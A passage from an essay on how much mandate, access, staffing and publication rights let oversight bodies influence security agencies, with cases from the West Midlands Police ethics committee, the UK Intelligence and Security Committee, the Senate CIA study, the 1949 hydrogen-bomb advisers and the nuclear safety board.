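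France's defence ethics committee took on narrower subjects. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, set it up in January 2020 with 18 members. Its first opinion was on augmented soldiers, whose abilities the army might extend with drugs, implants or other technology. The committee accepted research in the field but opposed genetic and eugenic methods, and augmentations that would threaten a soldier's free will, dignity or return to civilian life. Parly welcomed the opinion and said that France had no current plans for invasive augmentation, so on the four-part test there was no plan to change. The opinion may still deter future plans, but there is no withdrawn proposal as evidence of that.

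The committee's second opinion, in April 2021, advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, while permitting weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders stayed in control. Parly had already said in April 2019, in the speech announcing the future ethics committee, that France would not let a machine acting fully autonomously decide who lives or dies. The committee worked out a distinction useful to officials and lawyers, but on the main point it agreed with the minister who had appointed it. This is close to what Boswell calls the substantiating use of experts, although the committee may simply have thought Parly was right.

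### The West Midlands committee

Unlike any of these defence bodies, the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police examines named projects. The region's police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, set it up with the force in 2019. Its members are independent volunteers, and its first chair was Marion Oswald, a legal academic. The force's data laboratory brings the committee proposals for analysing police records or predicting crime. The committee can support a project, ask for changes or more information, or advise against it. It publishes its advice and many of the papers on the commissioner's website.

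The police panel is still advisory, and the chief constable can overrule it. But it usually considers whether a particular team should carry on with a particular tool. One of the first proposals, in 2019, was a model to help officers identify known offenders likely to move on to more harmful crimes. Members sent the proposal back with questions about the data and about what officers would do to the people the model identified. A defence panel could have asked the same questions about a case study, but here the team had to return with answers.

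The committee's best-known decision concerned a tool for predicting serious violence. The Home Office funded the work through the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led for several forces. The tool was meant to estimate who would commit a first violent offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. Its developers at first reported accuracy of up to 75%, but then found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. After they corrected it, accuracy fell to between 14% and 19% for the West Midlands, as Wired reported in August 2020. The committee unanimously opposed continuing with the tool in its current form, and the police never used it in operations.

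This case comes much closer to passing the four-part test than anything in the British defence panel's minutes. There was a tool, a proposal to continue with it, a recorded objection and a halt. The fourth part is uncertain because the developers had found the error themselves, and a tool that was wrong at least four times out of five might have been dropped without any committee. The committee probably contributed by making the failure public and making it harder for the team to continue quietly in the hope of better results.

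### Whether review has to come before the money

A panel probably matters most when it must approve a specific proposal before anyone commits money, because a plan is easy to change while it is still on paper. Once there is a contract, a team and a delivery date, an objection can end someone's career or trigger a penalty payment, so officials have a reason to reinterpret a principle rather than change the programme.

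These cases support the part about specific proposals better than the part about money. The British panel allows a useful comparison because its membership stayed largely the same. The text changed when officials gave members one to amend, whereas case studies led only to discussion. The West Midlands committee was given tools to judge and could send them back. Comparisons between the two bodies are harder to interpret, because the West Midlands committee also published its advice and the officials whose work it judged did not chair it. Those differences may explain as much as the mandate does.

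The Home Office had already spent a good deal on the wider analytics programme when the committee opposed the violence tool, but the tool was not yet in use, and the objection seems to have come early enough. A review before funding would not have caught the error, which came to light only after the developers had built the model. They could have promised 75% accuracy in good faith, and the committee would have had no figures to check the claim against.

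Taddeo told the House of Lords that checking an AI system before use is no longer enough, because its behaviour can change in a new setting or under an adversary's influence (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She suggested running a copy of the system under controlled conditions and raising an alarm if the deployed one drifts too far from it. A panel with a mandate only at the funding stage would never see that alarm. It would be better for the panel to review the proposal, while it can still ask whether anyone should build the system, and later the test results, to find out whether the system works.

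Principles can also cover uses of a tool that project review misses. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, was the source of a false claim in the force's case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match. The claim concerned a previous fixture that had never taken place. A committee can examine a proposal to buy an assistant like Copilot, but it can't examine every use that officers later find for it. A general rule that somebody must check the output can cover those uses, if officers follow it.

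## Access: papers, witnesses and staff

A mandate to review programmes doesn't help a panel much if the people running a programme decide what the panel sees. A panel may also have some forms of access without others.

Suppose an intelligence service has software that listens to intercepted phone calls and picks out the ones an analyst should hear. The service gives its panel a twelve-slide briefing that lists the software's accuracy as 94%. Members can ask only about things they have heard of. If they can also request documents, they can ask for the test report behind the 94%, though the service can reply that it is too sensitive to share. If they have a right to require documents, they can demand everything the project team wrote, and may discover that the team ran four tests and put the best result on the slide.

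The papers may not explain what happened to the other three results, so the panel also needs witnesses, such as the engineer who ran the tests and remembers what her manager said about them in the corridor. It needs its own technical staff too, because a retired judge could read a page of results several times without seeing a technical flaw. Technical staff might notice that half of the test calls were also in the software's training data, so the 94% partly measures memorisation.

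Committees in London and Washington both investigated the treatment of prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. Each began with what the agencies chose to tell it and later obtained a huge number of documents, but neither could question most of the officers involved.

### The British committee before 2013

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Rendition* (2007) dealt with moving prisoners between countries outside the normal legal process. According to a 2007 press notice from the committee, its job at the time was to examine the "expenditure, administration and policy" of the three British intelligence agencies, which did not include operations. The committee could ask for information, but the head of an agency could refuse to share anything sensitive, including details of particular operations.

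The committee questioned the agency heads and government ministers, and spoke to campaign groups such as Liberty, according to *UK Agencies and Rendition* (2007), a press release the Cabinet Office issued on the committee's behalf. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, also employed the committee's staff. JURIST's *No evidence of direct UK involvement in US renditions* (2007) reported that the committee found no evidence that Britain had been directly involved in rendition flights through its airspace, but did find one case of "inadvertent" help. The committee considered secret detention to be mistreatment in itself, and thought that Britain must never approve a rendition that might lead to it.

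New facts soon emerged from outside the committee. In February 2008 David Miliband, the foreign secretary, told Parliament he had learned from the Americans that two of their flights, each carrying a prisoner, had stopped at the British territory of Diego Garcia in 2002. Later that year Binyam Mohamed, a British resident then held at Guantánamo Bay, went to the High Court in London to obtain documents about his treatment. The judges noted that the agencies had not given the committee the papers they disclosed in the case. Police later found that MI5, the domestic security service, had supplied the Americans with information about Mohamed and questions to put to him between 2002 and 2004, when he was in Morocco for at least part of the time. They did not find enough evidence to charge an identifiable person. The committee did not know which papers to ask for and, unlike the court, could not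 order the agencies to disclose them.

### What the files contained

The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended the committee's remit to operations, though mainly finished ones of significant national interest. It also obliged the agencies to provide the information the committee required unless a minister, rather than the agency's own head, decided to withhold it.

The first big test came that December, when the government asked the committee to take over a closed inquiry into detainees. A judge, Sir Peter Gibson, had been preparing the inquiry when new police investigations led the government to close it. The committee agreed on condition that it received all of Gibson's material and that the government supplied staff. Theresa May, who was Prime Minister when the work ended, described the result in *PM Written Statement* as two reports, one covering 2001 to 2010 and the other current issues.

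The Intelligence and Security Committee reviewed 30,000 original documents over the whole inquiry, requested another 10,000 and took 50 hours of oral evidence, according to its report *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018). Its staff worked 30,000 hours, roughly 18 years of full-time work for one person. British personnel had taken part in between 2,000 and 3,000 interviews of detainees, and the documents contained 863 named cases. The committee grouped the cases that concerned it by what British personnel had done.

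| What the committee found in the records | Cases or incidents |
|---|---|
| Made verbal threats | 9 |
| Were directly involved in mistreatment that others administered | 2 |
| Appeared to have seen others mistreat a detainee | 13 |
| Heard from detainees that others had mistreated them | 25 |
| Heard from foreign services about apparent mistreatment | 128 |
| Kept supplying questions or intelligence when they knew of or suspected mistreatment, or should have | 232 |
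| Received intelligence from detainees when they knew of mistreatment, or should have suspected it | 198 |
| Paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition | 3 |
| Suggested, planned or agreed to a rendition | 28 |
| Provided intelligence that enabled a rendition | 22 |
| Failed to act to prevent a rendition | 23 |

The rows can't be added up, because one prisoner's case may appear in several. Some of the numbers depend on the committee's judgement of what officers should have suspected. The records were incomplete, and the committee called all its conclusions provisional.

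Even so, the committee found far more than it had before. In 2007 it reported one case of inadvertent help with a rendition. In 2018 it reported three cases in which the agencies had paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition, which it called "simple outsourcing of action they knew they were not allowed to undertake themselves". Academics who had studied Britain's part in rendition for years, and had given evidence to the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that British involvement was greater than they had documented.

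The committee made best use of the files by counting the cases in them. It found 38 cases in 2002 alone in which officers had witnessed or heard about mistreatment, and their head offices had received the reports. In its 2005 report on detainees, the committee had counted fewer than 15 occasions, over the whole period up to then, on which intelligence staff reported actual or potential breaches of the rules. The agencies argued that the early reports of mistreatment were "isolated incidents". An officer who had seen one prisoner abused could honestly believe that, and the committee might have believed it too if it had heard about only one case at a time.

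The new Act was only part of the explanation. Gibson had already assembled many of the documents, court cases and police investigations had drawn attention to the subject, and the 2018 inquiry covered much more than rendition. The government had also agreed to cooperate, at least at first. But with only its old right to ask for information, the committee would have struggled to get most of this material, or to know that it existed.

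The two inquiries agreed on one point, that there was no evidence an American rendition flight had passed through Britain itself with a detainee on board. In the 2018 inquiry, however, the committee also checked how the government kept flight records, and concluded that they were patchy and unreliable. The finding was therefore a much weaker reassurance than it had seemed in 2007.

### The 23 witnesses

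By July 2016 the committee had covered the subject broadly and wanted to ask the people who had been there about particular events. The current heads of the agencies had answered many questions, but they had not been involved at the time. The committee gave the government a list of 23 witnesses from the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) and planned to ask for a similar number from MI5.

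In September the government refused to let the committee hear officers who were "junior at the time". It relied on a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the Prime Minister, which refers to evidence from "senior officials". The committee replied that many of the 23 officers had since become senior, and that the Cabinet Secretary's letter at the start of the inquiry had allowed for "other officials from the Agencies".

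May answered in January 2017. She also ruled out anyone who was or had been involved in civil or criminal proceedings, because it was unclear how far the law would protect them. The two restrictions cut the list from 23 to four. Those four could not discuss the specifics of their operations or fill gaps in the timeline, and the committee could not quote them. It asked her to reconsider in March 2017, received no reply, and closed the inquiry.

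The government had a reasonable case for some of this. Parliamentary committees do not normally question junior staff, and an officer whom detainees might sue has good reason to stay quiet. The committee answered that under the 2013 Act nobody could use a witness's evidence in civil proceedings, or against that witness in criminal ones. Neither of May's reasons explains why the remaining four could not talk about what they had done, a condition that kept the committee from learning much from the witnesses it could hear.

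The gap affected the most important question, whether managers had deliberately ignored the abuse, because the committee could not question the people most likely to know. Managers had a possible reason to ignore it, since Britain depended on American intelligence and complaints might have put access to it at risk. The committee found no "smoking gun" in the documents to show that ignoring mistreatment was a policy. But managers who wanted to avoid the subject would probably not have said so in writing, so the lack of a document is weak evidence that no such policy existed.

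When the government published its formal response that November, May (2018) began her account of the findings by saying that the committee had found neither physical mistreatment by British personnel nor detainees on flights through Britain. She had barred the inquiry's most important witnesses. Whenever a panel with incomplete access reports that it found no evidence, a government may emphasise that result in this way, even if the panel explains, as this one did, what it could not examine.

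### Who employs the committee's staff

A committee also needs staff to read the material it receives. When Parliament passed the 2013 Act, ministers and the Intelligence and Security Committee agreed on an office of 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The organisations the committee oversees grew over the same period.

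| Organisation | Staff in 2013 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's own office | 15.1 posts | 9 posts |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

The Cabinet Office housed the committee's staff and also contains the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, so it decided how many people would examine its own intelligence work. The government had accepted in 2013 that this was untenable and that the committee's office should move out. A move to Parliament proved impossible, so the staff stayed, with promises that officials would not influence them. The committee reported that its staff had come under exceptional pressure and that the Cabinet Office had "completely ignored" these promises in recent years.

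With so few posts, the committee could not bring in the specialists it wanted to help it with new technology. An inquiry into cloud computing that began in May 2021 was still unfinished in March 2025, though a general election and the committee's other troubles also slowed its work. The committee's right to information applied mostly to organisations on a list drawn up in 2013, and since 2018 the government had moved more security work into ordinary departments that were not on the list.

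In March 2024 the Intelligence and Security Committee decided unanimously to set up an independent office. It also asked for 15 extra staff for a limited period. The deputy prime minister agreed to the extra posts shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act on the decision. In May 2025 the committee warned publicly that without more resources it would be unable to "keep its doors open". The warning appeared under the heading "Oversight crisis" in its *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee*, which gave a Cabinet Office address for the press officer.

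Written confirmation of the extra posts arrived twelve days later. In July the committee met the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, its first meeting with a prime minister since 2014. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister* called it "a very positive reset". Starmer agreed to the extra resources and promised to explore all options for making the committee independent and to work with it on its remit. The committee thought a separate office would probably require changing the 2013 Act.

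The question became more pressing in February 2026, when the House of Commons called on the government to publish papers about Lord Mandelson, a former minister. Under a compromise, the Intelligence and Security Committee would decide what the government could withhold, according to the Institute for Government. By March the committee had agreed a procedure with the Cabinet Office and approved a first redaction (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). So it was ruling on redactions proposed by the Cabinet Office with help from staff the Cabinet Office employed. In *Cabinet Office*, the committee's former chairman, Sir Julian Lewis (2026), reminded MPs of its concern about the department's "dominant role" in its affairs.

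Ministers' answers since then suggest more progress on money than on powers. Asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses, and punish intelligence officers who misled it, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2013 Act was designed to give the committee the access it needed (*Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). Later in April, Jarvis answered a question about extra staff by pointing to what the Cabinet Office had agreed with the committee. An MP then asked whether the new money would pay for legal advice on the Mandelson papers from outside the government. Nick Thomas-Symonds replied that the government does not comment on the committee's resourcing decisions (*Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026).

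In June 2026 reformers were still calling for changes to the Act. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that Andy Burnham was Prime Minister by November, so Starmer's promises now depend on a successor. That month Catherine Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, wrote to the committee's chairman about another batch of Mandelson papers that might need redactions. The committee had taken on more work before anyone had decided who its staff should answer to.

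The heads of the intelligence organisations often describe the committee as part of their "licence to operate". That is a fair description of oversight if the committee can really examine the organisations, but otherwise it describes legitimation. The nine posts are probably a better guide to whether the committee can examine them than the heads' praise is.

### The Senate's study of CIA detention

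The US Senate's intelligence committee had its own staff and the power to summon witnesses, but for the first four years of the CIA's detention programme it received little more than briefings on the programme. The CIA began waterboarding a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002. It briefed the committee's chairman and vice-chairman on its new interrogation methods the following month, but did not brief the other members until September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush publicly announced the programme.

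Briefings were also poorly recorded. In 2009 the CIA listed those it had given to members of Congress. Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate committee in 2002, checked the list against his daily notebooks and found that three of the four briefings listed for him had not taken place. The agency accepted the correction.

In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its interrogations. This led Michael Hayden, the agency's director, to offer Senate committee staff the written cables about the interrogations instead. The cables differed so much from what the CIA had told the committee that in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

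The CIA insisted that Senate staff work in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up. It hired contractors to read every page before the staff could, then delivered the pages with no index. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later called this "a true document dump". Her staff asked for a search tool and eventually reviewed more than six million pages. The White House held back about 9,400 further documents while it considered whether to claim executive privilege, and the committee never got them.

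The full study, *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*, ran to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of some 500 pages in December 2014. The committee counted 119 prisoners, of whom at least 26 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. It also compared 20 successes that the agency had often credited to its harsh methods with cables written at the time, and found the agency's account wrong in some fundamental respect in every case. The CIA admitted serious management failures, but disputed many of these findings and denied that it had systematically misled anyone.

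The committee did not interview CIA officers for the study. A federal prosecutor was investigating some of them, so the agency would not make its staff take part, and most of the committee's Republicans withdrew from the work. The Republicans later criticised the study for its lack of interviews. The Democrats replied that they had transcripts of what many of the same officers had told the CIA's inspector general. But the prosecutor had finished by August 2012, more than two years before the summary came out, and the committee could have reopened some questions then. The power to summon witnesses would probably have helped the British committee less than it hoped, because anyone who fears prosecution can still refuse to answer.

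### The search of the committee's computers

The CIA's control of the network led to a public dispute. Feinstein's staff had found drafts of an internal CIA review named after Leon Panetta, a former director. She thought the drafts supported some of the study's most critical findings, but the CIA believed the staff were not supposed to have them. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that the agency had searched her staff's part of the network. Its acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

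In March Feinstein said on the Senate floor that the CIA might have violated the constitution. Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into the committee's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general reported that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to investigate either side, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline for the five.

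The Senate paid its own staff, so the CIA could not reduce their number as the Cabinet Office did in London. But the staff relied on CIA computers, so the agency could see what they were reading, and in 2010 it removed about 900 documents it had already delivered. When investigators depend on the other side's computers, the number of pages they receive overstates their access.

### What the access changed

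The CIA's programme had already ended when the Senate committee published its summary. The agency had last used the methods in November 2007 and had held no prisoners of its own since April 2008, and President Obama had banned both the methods and the prisons in January 2009. On the four-part test, the study had no influence on the programme itself. The British reports came even later relative to the events they described. In both cases, access produced a detailed record of what had happened, which the agencies had not given their overseers and in some respects had probably never put together themselves.

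In Britain, May invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who inspects the agencies' use of their powers, to propose improvements to the guidance on detainees. The commissioner's office announced this on the day the reports came out (IPCO, 2018). In 2019 the government published new principles that explicitly covered rendition. This is a fairly good case of influence, though the government had also just apologised to a Libyan couple over Britain's part in their rendition and would have been under pressure anyway. But it refused to set up a judge-led inquiry that could have heard the missing witnesses.

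The result in the United States was a law. In November 2015 Congress limited interrogators in every agency to the methods in the Army's field manual and required the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to prisoners. Obama's order already contained similar rules, but a later president could have cancelled it without Congress. Congress had passed the same limit for the CIA in 2008, by 51 votes to 45 in the Senate, but Bush vetoed it. In 2015 the Senate vote was 78 to 21. John McCain, who had voted against the 2008 bill, sponsored the new version with Feinstein.

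The study probably won some of those extra votes, and supporters of the law cited it, but it was also easier to vote against a programme that had been over for years. The law may have been tested in January 2017, when newspapers published a draft order for President Trump that would have started a review of whether to reopen CIA prisons. The White House disowned the draft and the order never appeared. Trump's defence secretary and many senators opposed a return to torture, so the law was at most one of several obstacles.

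Giving the committees the same access earlier would have helped, but it would not have been enough on its own. In February 2003, while the programme was running, the CIA briefed Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee. She wrote to the agency's general counsel to ask whether the president had approved the methods, and urged the CIA not to destroy its videotapes. Secrecy rules prevented her from discussing the matter with most of her colleagues. The agency had no obligation to take her advice, and it destroyed the tapes in 2005.

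## Publication and the duty to reply

The CIA's general counsel replied to Jane Harman in 2003 but did not tell her whether the president had approved the interrogation methods. A right to publish would have allowed her to let other people judge his letter, and the agency would have had to answer her question if it had been under a duty to reply. Arrangements in other security organisations range from secret advice, which nobody has to answer, to public recommendations, which must be answered by a statutory deadline.

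### Secret advice on the hydrogen bomb

The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, had a nine-member General Advisory Committee. Its members were clearly experts. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its chairman in 1949, had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had Nobel prizes. The committee also had good access to officials. When it met on 29 and 30 October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, it heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the counsellor of the State Department and the commission's own intelligence staff.

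The commission wanted to know whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "super", or hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it, according to the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949). The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written to Oppenheimer that he leaned reluctantly towards going ahead. The eight thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, its explosion could be made as large as designers liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

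Six members, including Oppenheimer, argued that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage and that nobody should ever build a hydrogen bomb. They answered the objection that the Soviet Union might build one by arguing that an American programme would not deter it, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

Fermi and Rabi, in the minority, used harsher language but wanted a weaker commitment. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, so American restraint would depend on the Soviet response. They expected existing instruments to detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

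The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it urged the commission to study ways of producing more fissile material and to step up work on atomic weapons for tactical use.

Oppenheimer's committee advised the commission, but the decision belonged to President Truman, who heard from many other people. The five commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. Lewis Strauss, one of the two in favour, wrote to Truman separately, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for the bomb in Washington. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a paper answering the military arguments of Oppenheimer's committee, and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, sent it straight to Truman. Oppenheimer's committee had no right to see that paper or respond to it.

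On 31 January 1950 Truman met Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who still objected. By most accounts the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman then announced that work would continue on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb".

The scientists had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement explaining why the United States would hold back. Instead their report stayed secret until 1974. News of the project leaked within weeks, so Truman came under public pressure to build the bomb while almost nobody outside government could read the case against it. Publication might have made the public debate a little less one-sided, but it probably would not have changed the decision. The Soviet test had frightened Congress, and the Joint Chiefs' answer to the committee was that the country could not tolerate the Soviet Union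 alone having the weapon.

The committee's mandate may also have hurt it. By statute it advised on "scientific and technical matters", as its members recalled in Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952), *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*, but much of its case was moral. Officials could respect the physics and regard the rest as outside the committee's mandate. The physics was largely right. The 1949 design did not work, and the device the Americans tested in 1952 relied on an idea that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951.

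### The Russia report

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee must clear its reports before publishing them. It negotiates with the agencies over passages that might damage national security, then sends the agreed text to the Prime Minister. Under the 2013 Act, he can exclude material only if he considers, after consulting the committee, that it would harm the agencies' continuing work, so he can't remove a passage just because it is embarrassing. LSE's *The delayed publication of the Russia report demonstrates why reform is needed* explains that he still controls the timing, because he decides when to give his approval.

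The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian activity in Britain on 17 October 2019, after working on the text with the agencies for months. Prime ministers usually gave final approval within ten days, according to LSE's *Intelligence and Security Committee's report into Russian activities*. Parliament was to dissolve on 6 November for a general election, and by 5 November Johnson had still not approved the report.

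The committee's chairman, Dominic Grieve, asked ministers in the Commons what the Prime Minister was still considering, since the agencies had said that publication posed no risk. Downing Street had said that departments needed weeks more to consult each other. Grieve called this explanation "plainly bogus" (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee Report on Russia*, 2019).

Johnson approved the report soon after he won the election in December. By then there was no committee to publish it, because the old one had ended with the old Parliament. When asked about the delay, the government replied that the report belonged to the committee and was not the government's to publish (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*). This was correct, but it was also convenient for the government, because the Prime Minister nominates the committee's members. The new committee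 was formed on 14 July 2020 and published the report a week later, nine months after Johnson had received it.

The delay may not have concealed much. According to Bloomberg's *Russia Meddling Report Delayed by Johnson to Be Released Tuesday*, people familiar with the report said it contained "no nuclear bomb", and many in the intelligence community thought it was already out of date. But voters could not have known that in December. Control over timing is most useful to a government in the few weeks when people would pay attention.

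The government published its response on the same day as the report, as Johnson told MPs in a statement carried by Parallel Parliament. The committee had complained that nobody in government had looked for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, and wanted the agencies to assess it. The government replied that an assessment was unnecessary because it had seen no evidence of successful interference, which did not address the complaint that nobody had looked. The committee had more success with its call for Parliament to update espionage law. Parliament did so in 2023, though ministers had announced plans for new legislation before the report came out.

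### Recommendations that the energy secretary must answer

The US Department of Energy both runs and regulates the plants that make the country's nuclear weapons. In 1988, after revelations about dangerous conditions at some of them, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the energy secretary. The board has five seats, a technical staff, and inspectors based at five sites. It can't order anyone to do anything, but the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out what must happen when it makes a formal recommendation.

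1. The board sends the secretary a draft with its supporting evidence, and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It then sends the final recommendation, publishes it, and invites the public to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the answer. The board can allow up to 45 days more.
4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board must either reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.
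5. The secretary has 90 days after publishing the final decision to produce a plan for carrying out whatever the department accepted.
6. The department has a year to complete the plan. If it needs longer, it must tell Congress why and when it will finish.

There are exceptions. The secretary can report to the president and Congress that a recommendation is impracticable for budgetary reasons, or that it would interfere with meeting weapons stockpile requirements. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president makes the decision. Classified material is left out of the published versions. Otherwise, the secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond to it.

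### Two recommendations at one site

When workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina finished with Building 235-F in the early 2000s, they left behind a large amount of a very hazardous form of plutonium, which a fire could have released. In May 2012 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) recommended removing or immobilising the contamination. The energy secretary, Steven Chu, accepted two months later, and the Department of Energy produced a plan in December. The department eventually removed much of the plutonium and disconnected all the building's electrical power, which made a fire much less likely, according to DNFSB's *Ensuring DOE Safely Deactivates and Decommissions Nuclear Facilities*.

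It did not manage this in a year. ExchangeMonitor's *Savannah River's 235-F Risk Reduction Plan Delayed 29 Months* (2014) reported that the department had put back completion by 29 months that year, to May 2021, largely because of budget problems. The correspondence listed in the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2012-1, Savannah River Site Building 235-F Safety* shows that the department sent the board a revised plan on 3 June 2020 and announced only 19 days later that it had completed every action in it. The department may simply have been tidying up the paperwork, but the board went on asking about ventilation and the building's final state, and did not close the recommendation until May 2025.

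On the four-part test, this is a good case of influence, though a slow one. The plutonium had been in the building for years before the board objected, and much of it was then removed. The department would presumably have had to clean up the building eventually, so the board's contribution may have been to bring the work forward.

The board's other recommendation concerned Savannah River's tritium facilities, which handle a radioactive gas used in nuclear warheads. In June 2019 the board recommended better protection for workers, who could receive large doses if, for example, an earthquake started a fire. The department rejected the recommendation in September, and the board reaffirmed it in December. In January 2020 Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), made the rejection final. She wrote that workers and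 the public already had adequate protection, and that further measures would duplicate work under way. Congress received the reasons, but the procedure gave it no power to reverse the decision.

The campaign group SRS Watch reported this as the first rejection of a board recommendation, in *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019). It may have been the first outright rejection. But the board had also reaffirmed a recommendation in 2011, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011), which it has to do only when the secretary has rejected at least part of a recommendation.

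The two recommendations went through the same procedure at the same site, with opposite results. One difference is that nobody was using Building 235-F, so cleaning it cost money but did not delay production, whereas the stockpile depends on the tritium facilities. The secretaries and presidents were also different, and the department may have been right that its existing improvements were enough. Still, the two cases show that requiring the department to reply does not by itself determine whether it accepts a recommendation.

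### The dispute over access, and the board in 2026

In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the sites. Officials also claimed that the department, rather than the board, should judge what the board needed to see. Board members said at a public hearing that they feared losing access (Defense Daily, *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*), and Congress took their side. In December 2019 it changed the board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", and the law now requires the board to report denials to Congress every six months. The department rewrote its order and in 2022 signed an agreement with the board on how they would work together. Being able to complain in public probably helped the board more here than any formal recommendation could have.

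But the same Act also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, as noted in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The board needs three members for a quorum. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that it had two from January 2025 and has had one since October 2025, Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027. The auditors warned that after a year without a quorum the agency could offer essentially "only nonbinding advice", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review.

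The board stood to lose the ability to make recommendations that the secretary had to answer, though the secretary could always refuse its advice. The White House had still not nominated enough members by November 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) discussed the problem, so that ability should have lapsed in January.

The board's access then deteriorated again. In July 2025 the board told Congress that it had no denials of access to report (DNFSB, 2025). In March 2026 two senior officials instructed the department's field offices not to give the board drafts of safety standards, and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. In their memo, which Lee attached to a letter of complaint (DNFSB, 2026), they stressed that the board was only advisory and that the department had to protect its internal deliberations.

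Their case was partly right, because Congress did exclude the safety of atomic weapons themselves from the board's functions. But the officials left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

By the end of June the department had refused eight requests and left others unanswered for months. In a July letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026), Lee called these the most significant access problems in the board's history. Among other things, the department refused the board access to a regular call about safety across the sites and to the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The board also could not finish a review of electrical testers at Pantex, which are supposed to keep stray current out of nuclear explosives.

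The department still gives the board many documents. Greg Sosson, one of the memo's two signatories, said in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) that it supplies over 3,000 in a typical year. But in July 2026 the board complained that it could not see large numbers of draft directives then under revision. In August the department revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four, in an initiative called Project Velocity. The board can comment on a rule once it is in force, but by then the department has usually decided.

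The board's staff have kept working, and they monitored the plants during a government shutdown, when the department sent most of the NNSA's federal employees home and contractors carried on with nuclear operations. Lee continues to publish her letters, which is how outsiders know about the refusals. In late November a Nevada newspaper reported that the board still lacked full access to the state's nuclear site (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

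### When a reply is only words

Suppose a panel tells a weapons laboratory to replace the old sprinklers in a building where technicians machine explosives. If the advice is secret and needs no reply, the director can ignore it, and few people will ever learn of it even if the building burns down. If the panel can publish its advice and the director must reply, then to keep the old sprinklers she has to sign an explanation of why they are good enough. She will probably imagine somebody reading it aloud at an inquiry, and may decide to replace the sprinklers instead.

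Without a duty to reply, the panel bears most of the burden when it is ignored, because it has to keep asking and risks becoming a nuisance. The duty shifts some of that burden to the director, who must give reasons that could later look foolish, so it works best on officials who expect to still be around if their reasons do.

She could also accept the recommendation and set up a working group on sprinklers. This takes almost no money or effort and makes her look responsive, but the group may spend two years just agreeing on definitions.

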